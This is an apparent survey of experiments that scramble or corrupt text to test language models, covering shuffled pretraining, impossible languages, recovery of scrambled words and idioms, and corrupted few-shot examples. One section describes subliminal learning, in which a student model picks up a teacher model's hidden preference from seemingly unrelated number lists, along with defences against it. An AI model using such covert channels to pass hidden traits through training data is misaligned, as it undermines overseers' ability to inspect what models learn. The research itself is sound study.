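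Models pretrained on shuffled text fail most clearly on the pronoun tasks. To know who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know that Sid did the explaining, and only word order shows this, because either name could fill either role. Fine-tuning on normal examples was not enough to make up for the shuffled pretraining. The WSC and COPA figures are rough, though, because each task has only about a hundred public validation examples.

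The original claim holds in a narrower form. On GLUE and PAWS, a masked-word model can get most of the benefit of pretraining from text with the words of each sentence shuffled, if it later trains on normal examples. The shuffled text still contained some order, and the claim fails for tasks that depend heavily on who did what.

How much a model needs word order may also depend on how it is trained. *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (2022) found that removing position information made little difference when a model had only one hidden word to predict, but mattered more as the number of hidden words grew. When nearly the whole sentence is visible, a model can often predict the missing word without knowing the order of the rest.

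Shuffling can also remove everything useful from training data. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) first trained models on artificial sequences from five procedural tasks, then fine-tuned them to predict a chemical property. The sequences helped in their normal order, but shuffling their tokens eliminated the benefit for all five tasks. In ordinary prose, words in the same sentence tend to be related in meaning, and shuffling preserves that information.

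### "Impossible" languages

Random shuffling within sentences is one way to make an impossible language, meaning one that no human could learn. Such languages interest linguists because Noam Chomsky and others argue that people are born with a bias towards certain kinds of grammar and that language models have no such bias. Chomsky and his co-authors claimed in 2023 that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. If that is true, they would be poor models of how people learn language.

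Kallini and colleagues tested the claim on small GPT-2 models, which predict the next word. They trained a separate model from scratch on each of several altered versions of English, with five runs per version. Besides various shuffles, they reversed all or part of each sentence. Another version used a rule that depends on counting words, a kind of rule found in no known human language. It puts the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural four words after the verb, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf *s*".

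Normal English was always the easiest to learn. Shuffling within small windows did less harm than shuffling across a whole sentence, and reversal did little harm. Misplacing the verb ending barely changed average prediction error, but the models predicted the ending better when it came straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 shares a human bias toward *information locality*, where words that help predict each other tend to be close together.

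Jia and colleagues repeated many of these comparisons on larger models. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity compared with the matching normal text.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every other token first, then the rest | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
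| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | – |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages as long as the scrambling follows a rule. But the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on enormous amounts of normal text before training on the altered versions, so they may have needed to learn only the rule. Size alone also explains less than it seems to from the table, since the penalty for a fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% in Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model.

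#### Whether the comparisons are fair

Linguists who share Chomsky's doubts object to the choice of languages. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the late verb ending both introduces counting and separates the ending from its verb. Human languages do relate words that are far apart, but by phrase structure rather than by counting words. In "Will the dog in the corner bark?", "will" has moved to the front from after the whole phrase "the dog in the corner", however long that phrase is.

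A fairer comparison would separate the verb from its ending in both versions. One version could put the ending after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf *s* with glee", and the other could put it four words after the verb, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee *s*". If models learned both equally well, the difficulty Kallini and colleagues found would come from distance rather than counting words.

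Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the hardest languages are uninformative. Random shuffles have no word order to learn, and a fixed shuffle for each sentence length requires learning many separate rules, which any learner would find harder than learning one. They think the important result is that models easily learn several other languages that people supposedly cannot. Their criticism of the fixed shuffles is fair, but it applies less well to the late verb ending, which follows a single simple rule and was still somewhat difficult for models.

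#### Conflicting results in other languages

Studies beyond English have reached different conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average error than all its scrambled versions throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower error, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, normal Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for the model than English shuffled in windows of three tokens.

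In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons between real and altered versions of nine languages. The real version was easier to learn in only 28 of them, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, while reversing the sentence and swapping only the first and third tokens each made just two harder. The overall count is a crude summary because it gives small and large differences the same weight. But the researchers also report that most pairs of learning curves nearly coincided, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier findings.

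Ziv and colleagues note that their tokenizer, amount of data and training settings differed from those of the earlier studies. They argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on such choices.

The length of training may also matter, because a language that is slow to learn looks hard if training stops early. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, separated the speed of learning from eventual success. They built artificial languages in which the preceding *k* tokens give no information about the next one. That is, *I*(*W*; *C*ₙ) = 0 for every *n* ≤ *k*, where *W* is the next token, *C*ₙ is the *n* tokens before it, and *I* is the information that one gives about the other.

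They did this by interleaving several independent streams. With two streams, every other token belongs to the same stream, so a token's immediate neighbour doesn't help predict it. The control languages contained the same streams one after another. GPT-2 learned the interleaved languages more slowly, and the delay generally grew with *k*, but for every *k* from 1 to 8 it ended within 1% of the lowest possible error.

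A masked-word model learned both kinds equally easily, so the preference for nearby information may come from predicting text from left to right. These languages had only six tokens and no meaning, so the result may not hold for shuffled English. But it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage of real French, Italian and Portuguese over some scrambled versions faded as training went on.

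In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) treat the results so far as a starting point and regard both matches and mismatches between models and people as useful evidence. They think learning a language is a matter of degree, and propose changing the models, for instance by limiting their near-perfect memory of earlier words, to see which changes make them learn more like people.

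### Shuffled numbers in subliminal learning

Training data can also carry information largely unrelated to its apparent meaning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student came to prefer the same animal.

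Shuffling the numbers helps locate the signal because it keeps the teacher's numbers but changes their order. If the student still acquires the preference in full, the signal lies in which numbers the teacher produces. If the effect weakens, at least part of the signal depends on their order.

Order may matter. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), earlier research found that a teacher's preferences were carried in number lists mainly by "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Those choices depend on the preceding text, so shuffling would remove much of the context that makes them informative.

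The overall distribution of numbers might carry part of the signal too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a stricter control that replaces a teacher's numbers with independent draws from the same distribution, which removes any link between a number and its neighbours or the prompt. It also reports that the first number in each list became more predictable as the effect grew stronger during pretraining. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test the distribution separately from the order.

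Findings about numbers may not apply to other kinds of text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the student learned from paraphrases written by the teacher, and two of five preferences transferred strongly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight further tasks, but its strength varied widely. When the training data were summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes did not transfer.

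## Checking whether the model can recover the original

A model that does well on scrambled text may not need the information that scrambling removed, or it may restore the original text and then process it normally, as a person can turn "gtier" into "tiger" and then say what the animal eats. If the model restores the text, it can score well while making full use of word order and meaning. This is the recoverability objection to scrambling experiments, and it applies to the finding that models still label most shuffled sentence pairs correctly.

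The objection succeeds only if the scrambled text contains enough information to identify the original and the model being tested uses that information to do so.

### How often the words determine their own order

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) measures how often a program can rebuild a sentence from its words alone. The program starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in three to five places, rearranges the pieces, and keeps a change if GPT-2 assigns the new sentence a higher probability.

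One test sentence was "Restored in 1967, the beautiful exterior is complemented by the fine period furniture housed ...". Its 15 words, with "the" appearing twice, have about 650 billion distinct orders. The search found the original within ten steps. GPT-2 assigned it roughly ten million times the probability of the next-best order the search found, because almost every other arrangement is ungrammatical.

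Other sentences can't be recovered this way. "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" uses the same words as "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat", and both are grammatical. A model that picks the more probable order will have the cat chase the mouse, and will be wrong whenever the mouse chased the cat in the original. The search made this kind of error on real text too, turning a sentence about Mao Zedong furthering Marx and Lenin's thesis into one where Marx and Lenin further Mao's.

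To see how common such failures are, Whitammer and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages with the last seven tokens in unknown order. GPT-2 ranked the true order first among the 5,040 possibilities 83% of the time. When it weighted the possible orders by their probability, it predicted the next token correctly 36% of the time, compared with 38% when it knew the order and 14% when it treated all orders as equally likely. The passages came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so it may have seen some of them before.

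Three people compared rebuilt Wikipedia sentences with the originals. For sentences under 20 words, more than half of their ratings were "similar" or "identical" in meaning, but that proportion dropped sharply as length increased. All of these results are for English.

The researchers also tested BERT classifiers on GLUE sentences in their original order, in random order, and in the order that the GPT-2 search produced. The last column below shows the share of the performance drop from shuffling that the search reversed.

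| Task | Original order | Random order | Rebuilt order | Share of loss reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 100% |
| QQP | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 81% |
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 76% |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 | 75% |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73% |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 47% |

Whitammer and colleagues conclude that unordered words account for about 95% of accuracy on the entailment tasks. They divide accuracy on unordered words by accuracy on ordered text, without first subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. Subtracting it from both gives 91% for MNLI, which still means the words contain most of the information the task needs.

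But the table also counts against the recoverability objection for BERT. If BERT had already been restoring the sentences, using GPT-2 to help restore them would have made little difference. A text can be recoverable even if the model being tested doesn't recover it, so researchers need to check each model.

### Words with scrambled letters

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within each word of recent news sentences and asked models to recover the originals. They left the word order and numbers unchanged, producing text such as "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna".

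They scored the answers by *edit distance*, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removed:

recovery rate = 1 − (total distance from original to answer) / (total distance from original to scrambled text)

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's results match this version. The scrambled sentences were about 135 edits from the originals on average, and GPT-4's answers were about 5.5 edits from them, a recovery rate of 96%.

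The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions about the scrambled sentences. They set the floor by replacing the letters with random ones. Their measure of success is the same as the retained share.

| Model | Recovery, first and last letters kept | Recovery, all letters scrambled | Questions: intact / scrambled / floor | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 97.7 / 93.4 / 62.1 | 88% |
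| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 78% | 97.1 / 81.8 / 52.6 | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 19% | 93.9 / 77.5 / 54.9 | 58% |
| Llama-2-70b | 71% | Below 0 | 88.4 / 67.9 / 57.2 | 34% |
| Falcon-180b | 83% | Below 0 | 84.7 / 65.0 / 57.2 | 28% |

A recovery rate below zero means the model's answers were further from the originals than the scrambled text was. Yet Llama and Falcon benefited somewhat from the scrambled sentences when answering questions. They may have recognised a few key words, or failed to follow the unusual instruction to unscramble a sentence. Either way, a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a model got nothing from the text.

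GPT-4 sometimes restored the original text before answering. Given a scrambled mathematics problem about two machines that make yo-yos, it wrote out the question with the words unscrambled, then solved it. On a set of mathematics problems, scrambling every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 67% to 64%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 53% to 30%.

Training may explain some of this ability. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on Wikipedia text with some scrambled words, its recovery rate on fully scrambled sentences rose above zero and passed that of Falcon, a model more than ten times its size. Ordinary training also provides some practice, because web text is full of misspellings. However, the researchers could not determine why GPT-4 did so much better than the other models.

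#### Few words become confusable

Letter scrambles are often reversible because few English words are anagrams of each other. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* counted about 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus. Ignoring the order of the inner letters makes only 0.12% of them indistinguishable from another word, and ignoring the order of all letters raises this to 1.27%.

These percentages understate the problem because they weight rare and common words equally. The words that become ambiguous when all their letters are scrambled include "with", "how" and "there". The study found about 36 million uses of such words in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, so around a third of running text would be ambiguous if each word were read alone. With only the inner letters scrambled, the figure is about 2.5%.

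Context resolves nearly all of these cases. The researchers hid each ambiguous word and had BERT choose among the candidates. It was right 96.6% of the time for words that differ only in their inner letters and 97.0% for full anagrams. It did badly on a few pairs that occur in similar contexts. When the right word was "spectre", for example, it chose "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time. The rest of the sentence was intact in this test, so a model reading fully scrambled text would have less usable context.

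The study also trained small BERT models on text with the letters of longer words sorted alphabetically. Their average GLUE scores were 0.675 with the inner letters sorted and 0.694 with all letters sorted, compared with 0.712 for normal text. The model trained on sorted inner letters reached 0.709 with four times as much training. But the models never had to unscramble anything, because sorting always gives a word the same new spelling, which a model can learn as if it were an ordinary word.

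#### Spelling and context

In *Word Form Matters*, Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models restore a scrambled word from its spelling or from its context. They scrambled long words inside passages, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with blanks. At each layer, they compared the model's internal vector for the original word, *x*, with its vector for the last piece of the scrambled word, *y*. Their score is the cosine similarity *x*·*y* / (|*x*||*y*|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

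In three Llama models, the two vectors started out unrelated and became more alike in later layers. The final similarity score was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled and about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on spelling, whereas people turn to context when the spelling is no longer enough.

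The experiment was not well suited to detecting an effect of context. Every target word had at least ten letters, and words that long rarely have anagrams, so context could add little. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the words after the target could not affect its vector. A test with anagram pairs like "form" and "from" would be more informative.

### Expressions with only one correct order

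Edit distance gives partial credit, so a reconstruction of shuffled words can score well even if it reverses who did what. Some sentences also have several acceptable orders. To allow exact scoring, Kang, He and colleagues (*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, 2026) built OrderProbe, a benchmark, from 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They removed any whose characters could form another established expression and tested the rest in each of the 23 wrong orders.

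The 12 tested models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions when they answered directly. Reasoning in writing first usually helped, raising GPT-4o from 23% to 38% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62%, but Qwen-3-8B fell from 16% to 13%. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script.

On average, the models recovered the original order 25% of the time in Simplified Chinese but only 5.7% of the time in Korean. Picking one of the 23 other orders at random would succeed 4.3% of the time, so the models were close to chance in Korean. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the writing systems. A Chinese character usually has a meaning, which helps a reader work out where it belongs, whereas a Korean character represents a syllable.

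These scores are far below GPT-4's 96% on scrambled letters, but that test used news sentences that kept their word order and provided plenty of context, and it gave most of the credit for a nearly correct answer. A four-character expression provides no context, and one misplaced character makes the whole answer wrong.

Models often explained an expression sensibly without restoring it. The researchers also scored the explanations by their similarity to accepted definitions. When DeepSeek reasoned in writing, it restored three times as many expressions, but its average explanation score barely changed (from 0.47 to 0.48). Models can apparently recognise an expression's meaning without reproducing its original order.

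A Chinese idiom that literally means "topple state, topple city" describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. Given a scrambled version, Qwen-3-8B explained it as the fall of a country and its cities, a reasonable interpretation of the four characters, while a DeepSeek model gave the idiomatic meaning. A model that has memorised the idiom has an advantage. To check how much this matters, Kang and colleagues made up new expressions, and the models did slightly worse on them. This control is hard to interpret because a made-up expression may not have a single correct order that anyone could work out.

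### Keeping the grammar and replacing the words

The reverse control keeps word order and grammar but removes the words' meanings. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) used "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, in which made-up words with matching endings replace words in ordinary sentences. The aim was to separate the effects of syntax and meaning on probes for grammar.

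Current models can often work out what a passage is about even when its content words have been replaced with nonsense. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, altered several passages this way and asked models to translate them back into English. In one passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair". On its own, the nonsense sentence could mean "He bought a used book", but the rest of the passage, also in nonsense, narrowed down the possibilities. The passage was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

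The translations kept the situation but lost many details. One passage was a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch cured meat is safe to eat raw. The model produced a post by a worried shopper who had tasted a product at home, searched online and found conflicting advice, but the product was MSG from a Chinese grocery. After a hint that the post was about the Netherlands, the model changed the product to smoked beef.

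In a more extreme test, the researchers replaced every content word in a legal passage with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro correctly inferred that the passage was about federal law overriding state law, and that the state was Massachusetts. But it replaced the hearing aid labels in the original with warnings on cigarette packages. The state's name can't be inferred from grammar, so the model must have drawn on its knowledge of American law, or perhaps remembered a similar text.

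#### When grammar and plausibility conflict

A model that fills gaps with whatever is most likely should have trouble when a text describes something unlikely. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested this with CenterBench, a benchmark of 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The nesting goes up to six levels deep. Half of the sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same grammatical structure but give each character someone else's actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

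Three models answering without written reasoning did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two levels. With more levels, they did better on the plausible sentences, by an average of just over nine points at level six. The gap was largest on simple questions about what someone did, where the models scored 79% on plausible sentences and 51% on implausible ones. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, they scored higher on implausible sentences (20% compared with 15%), perhaps because familiar associations led them to wrong answers on the plausible ones.

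The paper's headline figures are much larger, with median gaps of 26.8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.6 for DeepSeek-V3. Averaging the detailed results for Claude gives a gap of about 8 points in favour of plausible sentences. The two Claude figures are hard to reconcile unless the median is based on the size of each gap, regardless of which kind of sentence did better.

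With written reasoning, Claude's score on the easy questions at level six rose from 81% to 95% for plausible sentences and from 43% to 92% for implausible ones. On medium questions, however, reasoning widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences from almost zero to 13 points. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

Plausibility may not explain the whole gap. The implausible sentences also use different and often stranger verbs, such as "trumpeted at" and "echolocated", which could make them harder to follow regardless of who performs the action. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that the two can't be separated, because familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. Their comparison with people is too small to show much, since only three volunteers read each of eight sentences.

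### Does recovering meaning from structure count as understanding?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think that recovering the original takes more than retrieving stored text. A database can't look up "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", and a system that only repeats phrases from its training text would have nothing to repeat. The model has to combine many weak clues until one interpretation fits, which they compare to a person using context to read a blurred word. They consider this kind of pattern matching an ingredient of intelligence, and they think calling it "mere" pattern matching misses how much human thought works the same way.

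*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that nearly anything a model does can be described as pattern matching, so the useful question is which patterns it has learned. The paper uses tasks resembling invented languages, where the right answer is improbable in ordinary text but follows from instructions in the prompt. Models can match the answer key exactly or nearly, which is hard to explain by the statistics of ordinary text alone.

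The opposing view rests on the fact that a plausible reconstruction may differ from the original. The hearing aids became cigarettes, and a model that guesses this way would also have the cat chase the mouse when the original said the reverse. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that a model that analysed structure would do equally well on plausible and implausible sentences, so they take the gap between its scores on the two as a measure of how much it relies on familiar associations.

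That standard may be too strict, because people also use plausibility to interpret difficult sentences. A model that could never use grammar to reach an unlikely interpretation would be more worrying. Claude scored 92% on easy questions about the most deeply nested implausible sentences, so it often can, at least when it reasons in writing. Recovering typical text is weaker evidence of understanding than getting an unexpected message right, because only an unexpected message requires the model to override its expectations.

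### A procedure for testing recovery

A researcher can add a recovery check to any scrambling experiment. The check starts with asking the model to answer the scrambled item and, in a separate conversation, to reconstruct the original text. Asking for both in the same conversation could prompt the model to restore text it would otherwise have left scrambled.

The next step is to score the reconstruction. Exact match works for short items with one possible order. For longer ones, a person or another model should also judge whether the reconstruction keeps the original's meaning, especially who did what. An item with two sensible orders, like the cat and mouse sentence, belongs in a separate category because no reader could be sure of restoring the original order.

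The researcher then calculates the retained share separately for restored and unrestored items. Each group needs its own intact and floor scores because items that are easy to restore may also be easy to answer. The table gives an invented example with two possible answers per item.

| Group | Items | Intact | Floor | Scrambled | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored correctly | 240 | 92% | 50% | 88% | 90% |
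| Not restored | 160 | 85% | 50% | 58% | 23% |
| All items | 400 | 89% | 50% | 76% | 66% |

The separate results are consistent with the model restoring the sentence when it can and getting little from the words when it can't. The overall share of 66% alone might suggest instead that the model mostly ignores word order. If the items the model didn't restore had also kept most of their score, the words alone would probably be enough for the task, or the model could get the meaning without the exact order.

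Restored items tend to be shorter, so the researcher should compare items of similar length. To test whether the model uses its reconstruction when it answers, the researcher can ask the same questions about the reconstructions and look at the ones that changed the meaning. Suppose the original sentence has a mouse chasing a cat, and the model reconstructs it as a cat chasing a mouse. If the model also answers "the cat" when asked who did the chasing in the scrambled version, it may have answered from its reconstruction. A general expectation that cats chase mice would produce the same answer, so the test works best on items where the reconstruction is wrong in a way that the question alone would not suggest.

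## Corrupting the worked examples in a prompt

In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved problems before the one the model has to answer, which lets the model pick up a task without further training. The examples may give only answers or also include a *rationale*, the reasoning that leads to each answer. Researchers can corrupt these examples and leave the test question intact. If the score hardly changes, the model didn't need whatever they removed from the examples, but it may still have needed every word of the question.

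### One example in several forms

A corrupted example can have the wrong answer, an unusual format, or a rationale that is irrelevant, out of order or incorrect. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) distinguishes irrelevant steps, which are true but don't help, from inaccurate ones, which are on topic but wrong. Its example of an inaccurate step is "5 + 5 = 10" in a base-9 calculation, where the sum is 11.

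The table applies the main corruptions to an invented problem: "Tom has 14 apples and his sister has 20. They eat 9. How many are left?"

| What changes | The worked answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Tom has 14 apples and his sister has 20. Together they have 14 + 20 = 34. After eating 9, they have 34 − 9 = 25. The answer is 25. |
| Rationale removed | The answer is 25. |
| Label (the final answer) wrong | The answer is 61. |
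| Format broken | The question appears with no answer after it. |
| Steps wrong | Tom has 14 apples and his sister has 20. She has 20 − 14 = 6 more than Tom. After eating 9, since 6 + 9 = 15, they have 15 + 10 = 25. The answer is 25. |
| Numbers out of order | Tom has 14 + 20 = 34 apples and his sister has 14. Together they have 34 − 9 = 25. After eating 9, they have 20. The answer is 25. |
| Words out of order | After eating 14, they have 20. Tom has 14 + 20 = 34 apples and his sister has 9. Together they have 34 − 9 = 25. The answer is 25. |
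| Numbers irrelevant | Tom has 31 apples and his sister has 8. Together they have 31 + 8 = 39. After eating 5, they have 39 − 5 = 34. The answer is 34. |
| Words irrelevant | A bus carries 14 people and 20 get on. Now it carries 14 + 20 = 34. After 9 get off, it carries 34 − 9 = 25. The answer is 25. |
| Numbers replaced by symbols | Tom has α apples and his sister has β. Together they have α + β = λ. After eating γ, they have λ − γ = μ. The answer is μ. |
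| Words removed | 14 + 20 − 9 = 25. The answer is 25. |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels need to be right. They gave models 16 examples of a task such as sentiment analysis or natural language inference, and replaced each label with a random choice from the possible ones. Across 26 datasets, nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 points compared with correct labels. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. (The paper counts 12 models, but these are six models used in two ways, predicting either the label from the text or the text from the label.)

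Random labels are a mild corruption, because on a task with two labels about half are still correct. So the researchers also made every label wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they report, the models kept between 92% and 100% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Giving only the texts or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse.

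Min and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show a model the available labels, the kind of text it will receive and the answer format. The model has already learned in pretraining to associate a glowing review with the word "positive".

#### When the labels do matter

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J's accuracy on one hate-speech dataset differed by 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels on 17 datasets. In their own set-up, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or 31 points from all correct to all wrong.

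Their results were also less favourable to the original claim because they measured accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues had used F1 for classification, and had the model predict the label directly. The tasks that seemed least sensitive to wrong labels were mostly ones that the models could barely do even with correct labels, so accuracy had little room to fall.

Random labels are also a poor test of whether a model can learn from labels, since they contain no rule to learn. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, instead reversed every label, which gave models a consistent rule. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. Training on instructions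 made models less likely to follow the reversed labels, and Google's PaLM models trained this way never scored clearly below chance.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain these results by distinguishing *task recognition* from *task learning*. In task recognition, a model sees what kind of task the examples show and applies what it already knows. It uses the example texts *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ but not how they are paired:

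*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ}).

In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the example pairs. Pan and colleagues isolated task recognition by using random labels. They isolated task learning by removing the task description and replacing each label with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol that stayed the same throughout the prompt.

As models grew or received more examples, performance with random labels stayed roughly flat, while performance with arbitrary but consistent labels rose. With the largest models and 32 examples, performance was well above the random-label level when the labels were consistent. The small effect that Min and colleagues found is therefore partly due to the models they used, most of which had 13 billion parameters or fewer.

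### Wrong reasoning in the examples

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, corrupted rationales instead of labels. They tested the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 10.1% of the problems with answer-only examples and 27.4% with intact rationales. Replacing the numbers in the rationales with Greek letters lowered the score only to 25.7%, which preserved 90% of the gain over answer-only examples. Wrong equations lowered it to 24.4%, preserving 83% of the gain. With equations but no words, the model scored 10.0%, no better than with answers alone.

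The examples with Greek letters are weak evidence about incorrect reasoning, because the researchers also changed the example questions to use the same letters, which makes "α + β = λ" a valid step.

Wrong facts lowered the score far more on another task, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. The model scored 93.7% with intact rationales, 71.1% with answer-only examples, and 46.0% with wrong facts in the rationales. Each rationale names the athlete's sport and the sport that the activity in the sentence belongs to, and the answer depends on whether they match. An example that names the wrong sport but gives the right answer contradicts the rule the model needs.

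#### Validity, relevance and order

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in all eight arithmetic examples by hand so that the steps no longer led to the answer, although seven of the eight still ended in the correct one. They also tested relevance and order separately by corrupting the valid rationales in the ways shown above.

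The next table gives results on GSM8K. The retained shares use answer-only examples as the floor.

| Corruption | Accuracy, text-davinci-002 | Retained share, text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps wrong | 39.5% | 73% | 92% | 76% | 101% |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8% | 62% | 90% | 84% | 105% |
| Words out of order | 25.8% | 31% | 68% | 31% | 100% |
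| Both out of order | 23.1% | 23% | 40% | 41% | 101% |
| Words irrelevant | 32.8% | 53% | 93% | 25% | 103% |
| Numbers irrelevant | 27.5% | 37% | 81% | 28% | 102% |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0% | Below 0 | 3% | 6% | 102% |
| Rationale removed | 15.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's best-known claim is that invalid reasoning preserves "over 80-90%" of performance. text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% with valid rationales and 39.5% with invalid ones, so it kept 81% of its score. But it scored 15.4% with no rationale at all. Subtracting that baseline from both scores lowers the 81% to 73%, so the invalid steps removed about a quarter of the benefit of valid rationales.

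Wang and colleagues also compared the answers problem by problem. The model solved 196 problems with only one of the two kinds of rationale: 134 with the valid kind and 62 with the invalid kind. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance, so validity had an effect, though a smaller one than relevance and order. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as further evidence that the validity of the examples has no strong connection with the quality of the answers.

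Rationales about a completely different problem removed nearly all the benefit, except in Flan-PaLM. Comparing them with the invalid rationales is slightly unfair, because all but one of the invalid rationales ended in the right answer, while those about a different problem ended in an answer that didn't fit the question. When only the words were irrelevant and the right answer stayed in place, text-davinci-002 still lost almost half of the benefit.

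The rationales the model wrote help explain the difference. When the examples were irrelevant, 15 of the 20 rationales the researchers inspected were irrelevant too, and many drifted to stock topics such as cats and dogs. When the words of the examples were out of order, 14 of 20 rationales were incoherent in the same way. But when the examples contained invalid steps, the model did not imitate them, and nearly all of its correct answers followed from valid steps of its own.

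#### Harder tasks

Critics objected that these experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks selected because earlier models did worse on them than people did. In one of its illogical rationales, "(not not True)" becomes "(not True)" because English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, such rationales worked nearly as well as valid ones and better than answers alone. The results varied widely between tasks, and the researchers could afford to test only one model, Codex.

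Preparing the prompts revealed errors in the published rationales for at least three of the tasks. One rationale changed −41 × −3 into −61 × −3 but still arrived at 123, the answer to the original multiplication. So earlier successes with supposedly valid examples came from prompts that already contained some mistakes.

Their illogical rationales stayed on topic and ended in the right answer, so, like the invalid steps of Wang and colleagues, they kept the features that seem to matter most.

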